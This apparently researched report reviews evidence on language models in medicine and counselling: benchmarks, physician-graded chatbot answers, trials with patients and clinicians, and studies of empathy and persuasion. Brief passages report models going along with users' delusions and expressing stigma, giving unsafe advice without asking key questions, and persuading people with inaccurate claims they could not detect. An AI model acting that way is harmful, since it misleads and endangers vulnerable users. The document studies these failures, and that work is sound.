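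The ranking on BRIDGE is better evidence than the scores, because the same rules applied to every model. Larger models generally beat smaller ones, and newer versions usually beat older ones. Most medical models scored no higher than general models. HuatuoGPT-o1-72B scored 41.0, against 41.6 for the general model its developers started from. Wu and colleagues partly blame outdated starting models and training texts drawn from research papers rather than health records. To test for contamination (test material in the training data), they gave models the opening of a test record and checked whether they could continue it word for word. Most tasks passed, so memorised records probably don't explain the ranking.

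### Patients' questions graded by physicians

Draelos and colleagues avoided word-matching by having physicians read the answers. They took 222 questions about internal medicine, women's health and children's health from search-engine suggestions and typed each one into four public chatbots in late 2024. Fifteen physicians graded the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. An answer counted as problematic if it fell below what a board-certified physician would write, and unsafe if acting on it could harm the patient.

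The physicians judged 21.6% of the answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to be problematic, compared with 27.5% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 31.5% for GPT-4o and 43.2% for Llama. They judged 5.0% of Claude's answers unsafe, compared with 13.1% of Llama's and 13.5% of GPT-4o's, with Gemini in between. The difference between Claude and Llama was far too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the differences in problematic answers among Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o.

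The most common fault was failing to ask an important question. When asked how to help a constipated child, GPT-4o suggested water or diluted fruit juice for a baby without asking the baby's age. Babies under six months should not have water, which can kill them. When asked about a child who had swallowed a penny, it didn't check whether the object could have been a button battery, which doctors must remove urgently. Llama correctly advised a parent to ask a child directly about suicidal thoughts, but didn't mention going to an emergency department if the child said yes. An exam question would have included the baby's age, so a model could get full marks without asking for it.

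All four chatbots gave acceptable answers to 80 questions and problematic answers to nine. If they had failed independently, those numbers would have been about 49 and about two. Some questions were evidently harder for every chatbot, including one about bleeding in pregnancy, where the right advice depends on how far along the pregnancy is. But one physician graded all four answers to each question, and a strict grader would produce the same pattern. The correlations between chatbots were still only 0.26 to 0.38, so most failures were limited to one or a few of them.

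Relying on one grader per question also makes the overall rates less certain than the comparison between chatbots. No physicians answered the questions for comparison, but Draelos and colleagues expect that physicians would give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time, partly because they can see the patient's records. People may also tell a chatbot more than they type into a search engine. A separate trial with 1,298 participants, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), examined what people do with a chatbot's answers.

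The four chatbots are two years old, and results from newer studies vary widely by topic. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* (September 2026) found that 9.3% of 300 answers about diabetic nerve pain were unsafe or potentially unsafe, but only six answers had major faults. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* found safety concerns in 15% of ChatGPT's answers about straightening teeth and 62.5% of Gemini's. Most of Gemini's faulty answers steered people too readily towards clear aligners. This looks more like a tendency than a gap in knowledge, and a general capability index would barely reveal it.

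Test formats can also hide a model's tendency to ask questions. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* cites a 2026 study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, underestimated the severity of 52% of emergencies. The researchers had made it choose one option after a single message. When OpenAI reran the test and let the model reply freely, the model asked for more information in more than 80% of the apparently dangerous cases. About 85% of those cases came from one scenario, according to the company. Asking is only the first step towards the right advice, but the chatbots of 2024 usually skipped it.

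### How physician-written rubrics work

Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, and an automated judge does the grading. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians helped build the benchmark, which contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025). A reply's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could earn.

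Here is an invented rubric for the question about the constipated child:

- asks the child's age: +7
- explains when to see a doctor urgently: +6
- suggests suitable foods for older children: +4
- uses plain language: +3
- recommends water without knowing the child's age: −8

The maximum score is 20 points. A reply that omits the question about age, recommends water and does everything else well gets 6 + 4 + 3 − 8 = 5 points, or 25%. If the physicians hadn't thought to include the penalty for recommending water, the same reply would score 65%. Draelos and colleagues object that HealthBench's rubrics penalise only the bad advice that somebody foresaw, when there are endless ways to give bad advice. Rubrics can also be unfair to a cautious reply. One that only asked the child's age in plain language would get 50%, although that might be the best thing to say first.

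The Decoder reports that the automated judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another. It also reports that answers from two 2025 OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, scored higher than answers written by physicians. These results are good evidence that general models can write thorough medical answers, but weaker evidence that they are better doctors, because a rubric with many criteria rewards completeness and busy physicians write briefly. OnPage's *AI matched or beat physicians on real-world clinical reasoning* refers to a more recent comparison with physicians, published in *Science* in April 2026.

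### General models against specialised clinical tools

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone tested whether tools built for doctors outperform general models, as would be expected if medical competence depended mainly on specialised development. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that they compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which draw on medical literature. The general models did better on MedQA's exam questions, on HealthBench and on 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. For the physicians' queries, three of twelve physicians graded each answer on correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing its source.

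OpenEvidence called for a retraction. Its main scientific objection was contamination, meaning that the general models may have learned the public test questions and their answers. For example, a model that would get 85% of unseen questions right, but has memorised the answers to a third of the test, would score 1/3 + (2/3 × 0.85), or 90%. That is five points higher than an equally good model that has memorised nothing. Kucharski quotes a second objection, that HealthBench rewards arbitrary style choices. In one case, OpenEvidence said, its tool scored 20% worse for leaving out a particular email header. The company also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, because the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a tool of their own.

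Oermann stood by the results and said that the team had disclosed its relevant interests as required. Peer reviewers had raised concerns about the two public benchmarks, and the team had added the physicians' queries in response. Those questions were new, so contamination can't easily explain a lead on them. Two outside experts interviewed by Spichak, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, found this part of the study the most convincing. Ghassemi added that general models are more fluent, which may have helped them with the graders. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that others could not reproduce the work because the team had published only some of the questions. It would be inconsistent for OpenEvidence to dismiss exams altogether, since, as Kucharski notes, it advertised a perfect score on the US licensing exam in 2025.

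A later preprint found OpenEvidence ahead of the general models. The company helped collect the data and paid the physicians who graded the answers. The questions were real queries to OpenEvidence, according to *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, a blog post by iatroX, another company in the field. Doctors may take different questions to different tools, which could explain part of the disagreement. Rodman uses OpenEvidence to look up something simple, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. A test made from OpenEvidence queries would then favour the kind of question it handles best.

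Even on the less favourable reading, general models not designed for clinics performed about as well as products made for doctors. BRIDGE also supports this, as does Kim and Yoon's review of clinical evaluations. For answering a doctor's written question, a model's general capability seems to matter at least as much as whether the product is labelled medical. The comparison doesn't show that either kind of tool is good enough to rely on.

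### Where current models stand

*InclusionMed* dropped the original HealthBench from its rankings because the eight models scored almost the same on it. It kept HealthBench Professional, a harder successor with 525 cases in which a clinician asks the model for help. According to OpenAI's summary, reproduced by Wizwand, the company deliberately included many cases that were difficult for its recent models, and physicians were trying to make the model fail in about a third of them. The scores therefore understate how well models would do on ordinary questions.

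The table shows how the ten models that ranked highest in *InclusionMed*'s overall index scored on four groups of cases. The groups may overlap, because one case can test several things.

| Model | Medical understanding | Patient communication | Safety and ethics | Psychiatry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60.4 | 64.4 | 51.0 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.7 | 69.8 | 58.9 | 64.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.6 | 68.4 | 48.4 | 45.4 |
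| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 82.0 | 62.5 | 70.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.6 | 78.5 | 59.9 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 59.5 | 61.4 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 59.9 | 73.2 | 49.1 | 62.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 63.5 | 78.3 | 36.4 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 47.6 | 51.3 | 23.3 | 23.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.0 | 62.9 | 27.6 | 25.4 |

Models with better medical understanding also tended to do better in psychiatry, with a rank correlation of 0.82. This supports the university's inference, but the sizes of the gaps do not. The nine models other than Qwen3.8 Max are within 7 points of one another in medical understanding but span 45 points in psychiatry. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 have the same overall index score, 48.9, yet they are 19 points apart in psychiatry, the area most relevant to the university's students.

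Psychiatry is one of many specialties in the 525 cases, so each of these scores is probably based on a few dozen cases at most, and some of the gaps may be due to chance. OpenAI also designed the benchmark, and its models may fit its idea of a good answer unusually well. However, OpenAI chose cases that were hard for its models, which should have put them at a disadvantage.

All ten models did best on patient communication out of six skills, and medical calculation and safety had the lowest median scores. This contradicts the common view that models know facts well but are bad with people. However, the users in these cases are clinicians, and drafting a clear explanation for a patient is easier than finding out what a frightened patient hasn't said.

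Models did worse when they had to carry out clinical work. In PhysicianBench, which *InclusionMed* also used, a model works through 100 cases in a simulated health-record system. It has to find information, place orders and document its work. The ten models failed 912 of about 6,700 checks, or 14%. A model completes a case only if it passes every check, and there are nearly seven checks per case. If the failures were independent, a model that passed 86% of checks would complete about 38% of cases. As with BRIDGE, strict scoring makes performance look worse than it does when each step is scored separately. Strict scoring is easier to defend here, because a correct diagnosis doesn't help the patient if the doctor never receives the test result.

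On CHI-Bench, which covers US healthcare administration and requires the whole workflow to be correct, the best models succeeded 25.3% of the time. GPT-6 Luna, a lower-ranked OpenAI model, ranked eighth of 22 on the benchmarks of medical reasoning and twentieth on those that required action.

*InclusionMed* started from 388 candidate benchmarks, only 79 of which involved more than one round of interaction. None of the five it used is mainly about helping patients or the public.

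## Medical trials with patients and clinicians

Physicians who grade a model's written answers can judge the advice, but they can't tell whether patients would have given the model the right facts or acted on its reply. To find that out, researchers have to run trials in which people use the model.

Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran the largest such trial with the public, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. In late 2024 they recruited 1,298 UK adults through an online panel and paid them £2.25 each. Participants completed up to two scenarios, imagining that they had the medical problem at home. In one scenario, a student develops a terrible headache during an evening at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice.

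Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a Cohere model that searches the internet before answering) or a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the controls used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group provided 600 answers.

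The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models. The table compares how often the models named a relevant condition when given that text and when conversing with a participant.

| Model | Relevant condition, from full text | Relevant condition, in conversation | Best course of action, from full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
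| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants using any of the three models did worse than the models had done alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well at choosing a course of action, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of up to about 48%. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

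The gap between 95% and 34.5% exaggerates how much accuracy fell when people used the models themselves. An answer needed only one correct condition and wrong guesses were not penalised, so longer lists had an advantage, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Choosing the right course of action matters more to a patient, and the models alone did so only 56.3% of the time on average, compared with 43.0% for all participants. For Llama 3, the difference between the model and its users could be due to chance.

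### Where the conversations failed

Models often did worse in conversation because users hadn't given them the relevant facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user left necessary information out of the first message. Only seven of those 16 users added symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Several users asked mainly closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could usefully say.

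The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that wasn't central to the problem, "pre-eclampsia" in one case and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. One model recommended an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation, although the participants lived in the UK.

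In one example, two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second person said that the headache had come on suddenly, the classic sign of such a bleed, so GPT-4o may have responded to a real difference, although Bean and colleagues treat this as opposite advice in response to very similar messages. A doctor would have asked the first person how the headache began. The advice to lie down was dangerous even without that detail, because the symptoms both people mentioned can also mean meningitis.

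Users also often failed to use good advice. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of its users' answers contained one, so at most about half of the conversations with a correct suggestion led to a correct answer. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions users listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. One person relied on the model because "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others used the models well. For example, when Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, the user corrected it and reached the right conclusion.

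More medical knowledge would have made little difference here. If GPT-4o had recognised a relevant condition from the full text every time, instead of 94.7% of the time, and the same proportion of successes had still been lost at later steps, its users' success rate would have risen from at most 34.5% to at most 36.4%. A more capable model might still help people more by asking better questions or explaining its advice more clearly.

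The participants didn't seem to notice how little they had gained. Those who used GPT-4o were more likely than the controls to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes.

### Exam scores and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues checked whether two tests that are easier to run would have predicted these results. For the first, they selected 236 licensing-exam questions from MedQA on the same conditions as the scenarios. The models usually passed, with scores above 60%, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while the participants' success rate was below 20%. Exam scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did.

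This comparison can't show whether more capable models help people more. Its 30 data points came from three models and ten scenarios, so it mostly tests whether a model's score on, say, gallstone questions predicts how well people handle the gallstones scenario. Some scores were also imprecise because there were only six questions on tinnitus and ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage. The university would need a similar trial with many models to learn whether its index predicts how well people do.

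In the second test, GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations with the three models. These simulated patients did better than people on both measures, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the best course of action in 57.3%. They were also much more consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly.

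The simulations poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. With GPT-4o as the adviser, when simulated patients chose the right course of action 30 percentage points more often in one scenario than in another, people did so about 10 points more often. The relationship was similar for Llama 3 and weaker for Command R+. For naming conditions, the simulated and human results were unrelated with all three models. The automated scores in Schmidgall and colleagues' psychiatric experiment had a similar weakness.

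A simulated patient that describes its symptoms clearly and follows good advice removes two of the main causes of failure. Simulations can still be useful for training, but a good score with simulated patients isn't evidence that real patients will get the help they need.

### Imaginary symptoms and newer models

The participants in the Oxford trial were not ill. They worked from a written list of symptoms, felt no pain or fear, and were paid £2.25, so they had little reason to persist. Real patients might try harder, or they might be too frightened to describe their symptoms well. The scenarios covered mostly common conditions, which are easy to look up, so a model might have more of an advantage over a search engine with rare conditions.

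The models are also more than two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them would benefit. Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the trial, concluded in a statement from Bangor University that "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". The results support this for the three models tested. Payne also warned that asking a model about symptoms can be dangerous. The evidence for that is mixed, because the control group was more likely than the people using models to name the most serious conditions but no better at choosing what to do.

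Newer tests have mostly examined models without human users. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) partially repeated the study in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of about half of emergencies. They gave 17 scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both as exam-style questions and as messages like those a patient might send. They attribute the failures to the exam format, and OpenAI's own rerun had also suggested this. But messages that researchers write in a patient's style may still include details that a patient would leave out.

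*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes another result from the original ChatGPT Health study. When family or friends played down the symptoms, the model's recommendations in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. The odds ratio was 11.7, but the estimate is imprecise (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6). This is worrying for a counselling service, because people in distress often play down their own symptoms.

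### A general model that takes the patient's history

A model can also lead the conversation instead of relying on the patient to know what matters. Google designed AMIE, its research system for medical conversations, to do this. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), AMIE and primary care physicians held text consultations with actors playing patients in 149 scenarios. The actors didn't know whether they were talking to AMIE or a physician. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes AMIE's diagnostic reasoning as comparable to the physicians' and in some respects better. The physicians were at a disadvantage, though, because they weren't used to consulting by text.

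Brodeur and colleagues then tried a version of AMIE with real patients at a primary care practice in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults chatted with it up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model with no medical fine-tuning, and later on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its instructions divided the conversation into phases, in which it asked about the main complaint, took a history and then asked further questions to distinguish between possible diagnoses. It kept a running record of the likely diagnoses and the facts still missing. Before suggesting any diagnosis, it summarised what it had understood and invited the patient to correct it.

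A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if, for example, the patient seemed at risk of harm or became distressed by the chat, but none of the supervisors had to. They added comments or corrections in three cases, one of them after AMIE described a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports up to six such cases. Even with no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate could be as high as 3%, since at that rate about one in twenty sets of 100 conversations would have no stops.

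Two patients missed their appointments, which left 98 for the analysis. Three internists later reviewed the patients' records to establish the final diagnosis.

| Where the final diagnosis appeared on AMIE's list | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55 of 98 | 56% |
| In the first three | 73 of 98 | 75% |
| In the first seven | 88 of 98 | 90% |

Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patients' own clinicians, without knowing which were AMIE's. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans. The clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

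These are good results for a general model that couldn't examine anyone. But the clinicians received AMIE's transcript and list of possible diagnoses before the appointment, so the two sets of diagnoses weren't independent. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, which was often the clinician's own judgement. If AMIE's list influenced that judgement, it made AMIE look more accurate. The study had no comparison group without AMIE, so it can't show whether AMIE improved anyone's care.

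The patients were also easier than average to help. They had a single complaint that didn't need emergency care, spoke English, could use a computer, and tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent patients. The study excluded mental health complaints because researchers hadn't validated AMIE for them. One patient who had booked for another reason turned out to want to discuss a mental health problem, and the researchers had to exclude them during the chat. A university service would meet such people regularly, and they are the ones it most needs to recognise.

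Google announced the study's publication in *The Lancet* in October 2026 (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026) reports that AMIE can now also conduct consultations by live video, though only in simulated settings so far.

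### A second opinion for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, uses a tool called AI Consult to check its clinicians' work. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship. As an officer fills in a patient's record, the tool sends the notes to GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to read a red warning before continuing but doesn't have to follow it. The instructions to GPT-4o include Kenyan guidelines and examples of what should trigger each colour.

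*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, where Penda had given AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers. Independent physicians graded the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer for every 14. These figures imply that, without the tool, the physicians found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half.

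Since the physicians graded written records, some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

A later trial focused on patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

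After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, although the raw rate was slightly higher. This can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics. Suppose the failure rate without AI is 1% at one clinic and 4% at another, and AI cuts both rates by a quarter. If 70% of the AI group but only 30% of the control group attend the second clinic, the overall rate is 2.3% with AI and 1.9% without it. The groups in Nairobi were also uneven, with 1,088 AI patients and 401 control patients at one clinic, and 90 and 585 at another.

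The adjusted difference wasn't statistically significant. The plausible effects ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the tool may help a little but is unlikely to help a lot. Failures were rare, which made a benefit hard to detect. Most patients in primary care recover within two weeks, and their recovery depends in large part on what happens outside the clinic. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

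Officers with the tool did keep better clinical records. In a sample of 2,000 visits, they had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. Patients in the two groups were equally satisfied, and the groups did not clearly differ in antibiotic use for fever or in treatment for high blood pressure. The model cost four US cents per patient.

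Michigan Public (2026) describes one case where the tool may have made a large difference. A clinical officer named Njeri heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said that without the tool "that child would have just gone home". A trial that counts failures over 14 days could easily miss this kind of benefit.

Like the participants in Oxford's trial, the clinical officers often didn't follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed only 19.5% and ignored 23.2%, and in 71.6% of cases the experts thought the officer's response wasn't justified. But 4.2% of the warnings were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, so officers were right not to follow every warning.

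Korom and colleagues had seen the same difficulty. During the first month of their study, officers who saw the warnings left only slightly fewer serious problems uncorrected than those who didn't. Penda then coached the officers, had respected colleagues promote the tool and showed officers how they compared with their peers. The improvement in care grew after that. Agweyu and colleagues did none of this in their trial, which may have weakened the tool's effect but kept conditions closer to ordinary use.

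### Physicians who follow too little advice or too much

Even expert users can perform worse than the model they are using. Bean and colleagues report that in an early randomised trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), access to a language model did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. They also cite a 2024 study in which physicians with a model did only slightly better on diagnostic problems than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. An earlier study of radiologists reading chest X-rays with AI had a similar result.

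Unlike the Oxford participants, physicians are trained to know which symptoms matter and to judge whether a suggestion makes sense. They still did worse than the model, which suggests that they sometimes preferred their own wrong answer to the model's correct one.

Physicians can also make the opposite mistake of trusting a model too much. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians made 736 paired decisions about skin conditions with help from a model that cited its sources. When recruiting them, the researchers didn't tell them that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong. The physicians became more accurate overall with the model's help, but they also relied on it when it was wrong.

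An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose physicians are right in 65% of cases on their own, and the model is right in 86%. With the model's help, physicians are right in 90% of the cases where the model is right, but only 45% of the cases where it is wrong. Their overall accuracy is then 0.86 × 90 + 0.14 × 45, or about 84%. They have gained 19 points overall but do worse in the cases where the model's answer needs correcting. Urging them to follow the model more often would raise their accuracy where the model is right and lower it where the model is wrong.

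### Who supplies the facts and who checks the answer

GPT-4o was one of the models in the Oxford trial and the model behind Penda's tool in Nairobi. In the Oxford trial, its users did no better than people with a search engine, while in Nairobi it helped clinicians make fewer errors. The two releases of GPT-4o weren't identical, but they would have scored practically the same on the university's index, so a difference in general capability is unlikely to explain the different results.

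The trials differ in how the model got the patient's information. In Nairobi, a trained clinician had questioned and examined the patient before GPT-4o received the notes. AMIE asked the questions itself. In Oxford's trial, the model mostly had only what the participant chose to mention. Doctors have long known how much a diagnosis depends on this information. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made from the referral letter and the patient's history, before any examination, proved correct for 66.

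The trials also differ in who checked the AI's answers. Penda's officers could reject a bad warning. AMIE's patients later saw a clinician, and a physician corrected errors in the meantime. Participants in Oxford's trial had nobody to check with. But the physician trials show that a qualified person is an imperfect safeguard, and the ignored warnings in Nairobi show that the person checking can also reject good advice.

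The two systems that did well were built for their tasks, but they used general models rather than specially trained medical ones. Google and Penda focused on the instructions, the order of questions and when to interrupt a clinician. Penda, for example, found that warnings came too late if the tool waited until the patient left for the pharmacy, because the clinician had already explained the treatment. These results support part of the university's inference, since a general model had enough medical ability to be useful in both places. They also suggest that the university would have to do similar work itself or buy a system from someone who had.

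None of these studies isolates the effect of any one difference. Clinicians differ from the public in many ways, and the studies measured different things. The AMIE study had no comparison group, and the improvement in Nairobi was in graded records, with no proven benefit to patients. A better experiment would randomly assign members of the public to two groups, give both the same scenarios and the same model, and instruct the model to take a full history in only one group. If that group did much better, most of the loss in performance in the Oxford trial would have come from missing facts. If it did not, the greater problem would be getting people to recognise and use good advice.

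The night-time chat service resembles Oxford's trial more than the others, because the student decides what to mention and nobody checks the reply before the student reads it. Missing information may also be a harder problem in counselling than in medicine. Someone with gallstones leaves out where the pain is because it doesn't seem important, and will say if asked, but a student who is thinking about suicide may leave that out on purpose.

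## Tests of emotional understanding and replies graded by counsellors

A counsellor helping a student who is hiding suicidal thoughts has to work out what the student feels and write a reply that makes it easier for the student to say more. Tests of emotional intelligence cover parts of this skill, and language models do well on them. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five published tests to six general models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81%, while the people who took the tests in the original studies, many of them students, averaged 56%.

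In one question, a colleague tells you in tears that he is losing his job, and you have a meeting in ten minutes. The test-taker chooses among five responses, such as cancelling the meeting to have coffee with him or telling him the meeting is too important to miss. The test designers took the correct answers from experts or theories of emotion and conflict.

Three of the tests are available online in full, so the models may have seen the questions in training. But memorization is unlikely to fully explain their performance. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new questions for all five tests, most of which did not closely resemble any original question, and people found the new versions of the tests about as difficult as the originals.

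These results support the university's inference because they came from general models, but the scores on individual tests support it less clearly. ChatGPT-o1, a reasoning model, scored higher than ChatGPT-4 overall (84% to 79%) but lower on managing another person's emotions (74% to 82%), the test closest to counselling. That test has only 20 questions, so the gap is less than two questions.

Like medical exams, these tests supply the relevant facts and include a good answer among the options, whereas a counsellor may hear only part of the situation and has to think of the answer.

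### Replies that readers find empathic

Models also do well when they write the reply themselves. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a review of 15 studies, found that in 13 of them raters judged chatbots' replies significantly more empathic than health professionals'. The pooled difference was 0.87 standard deviations, or about two points on a ten-point scale. The studies used only written text, and the raters stood in for patients.

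*Empathy on Demand* (2026) measured how replies about verbal harassment made readers feel. Participants felt better able to cope after reading models' replies than human experts' replies, by more than one standard deviation. The experts' replies did no better than those of non-experts. Participants gave their ratings straight after reading, so the results can't show whether the feeling lasts.

*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared how models and people with a background in psychology answered 101 requests for support posted on Reddit, to find out why readers like models' replies. Most of the models' replies followed one template. They restated what the person had written, said that the feelings made sense, and then gave advice or information. Depending on the model, only 1% to 11% of replies contained a question.

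This template works well for a single reply to a stranger's post, but a counsellor who hardly ever asked questions would not learn what a student had left out. The ratings also would not help the university choose between models, because they were so similar. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 averaged 4.18, 4.14 and 4.20 for empathy, compared with 3.71 for the human writers.

People may not want empathy from a model even if they like its replies. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose before each reply whether it would come from a human or a model. They chose humans more often, but when they chose a model, they rated its reply higher and felt more heard.

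### Persuasion by volume of information

A counsellor sometimes has to persuade a student to phone a friend or see a doctor, and in the study with videos of difficult clients, clinicians rated therapists partly on persuasiveness. Models are now better than human experts at some kinds of persuasion. In the main experiments of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a human, and rated their agreement again. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

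In another experiment, professional canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude by about 21 pence.

The models' advantage in the political debates seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, whereas debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limit also cut factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

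A counsellor rarely needs to make 37 factual claims, and a student who receives 300 words every few seconds has little chance to talk. The persuaders in these experiments also started with a fixed belief or action to argue for, whereas a counsellor often has to help the client work out what to believe or do. Persuasive skill could do harm if the model misunderstands the student and argues well for the wrong decision. The effects on political views shrank from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points about ten months later.

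### Unsuitable replies from older models

Researchers who started from clinical guidelines reached less favourable conclusions. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), Moore, Grabb and colleagues reviewed ten documents that guide or train therapists in the United States and Britain. They identified 17 features of good care, including treating clients equally, challenging their thinking when appropriate and not going along with delusions.

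Moore and colleagues then tested GPT-4o and other models from before May 2025. The models expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions and gave unsuitable replies to serious symptoms. Some replies encouraged delusional thinking, which they attribute to the models' tendency to agree with users. Larger and newer models did this too, so greater general capability had not fixed the problem.

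Moore and colleagues also argue that a therapist's relationship with a client requires human characteristics, such as an identity and something at stake. Better test results can't refute this argument, because it concerns what a therapist is. The argument is stronger against replacing a therapist than against offering a chat service for one difficult night.

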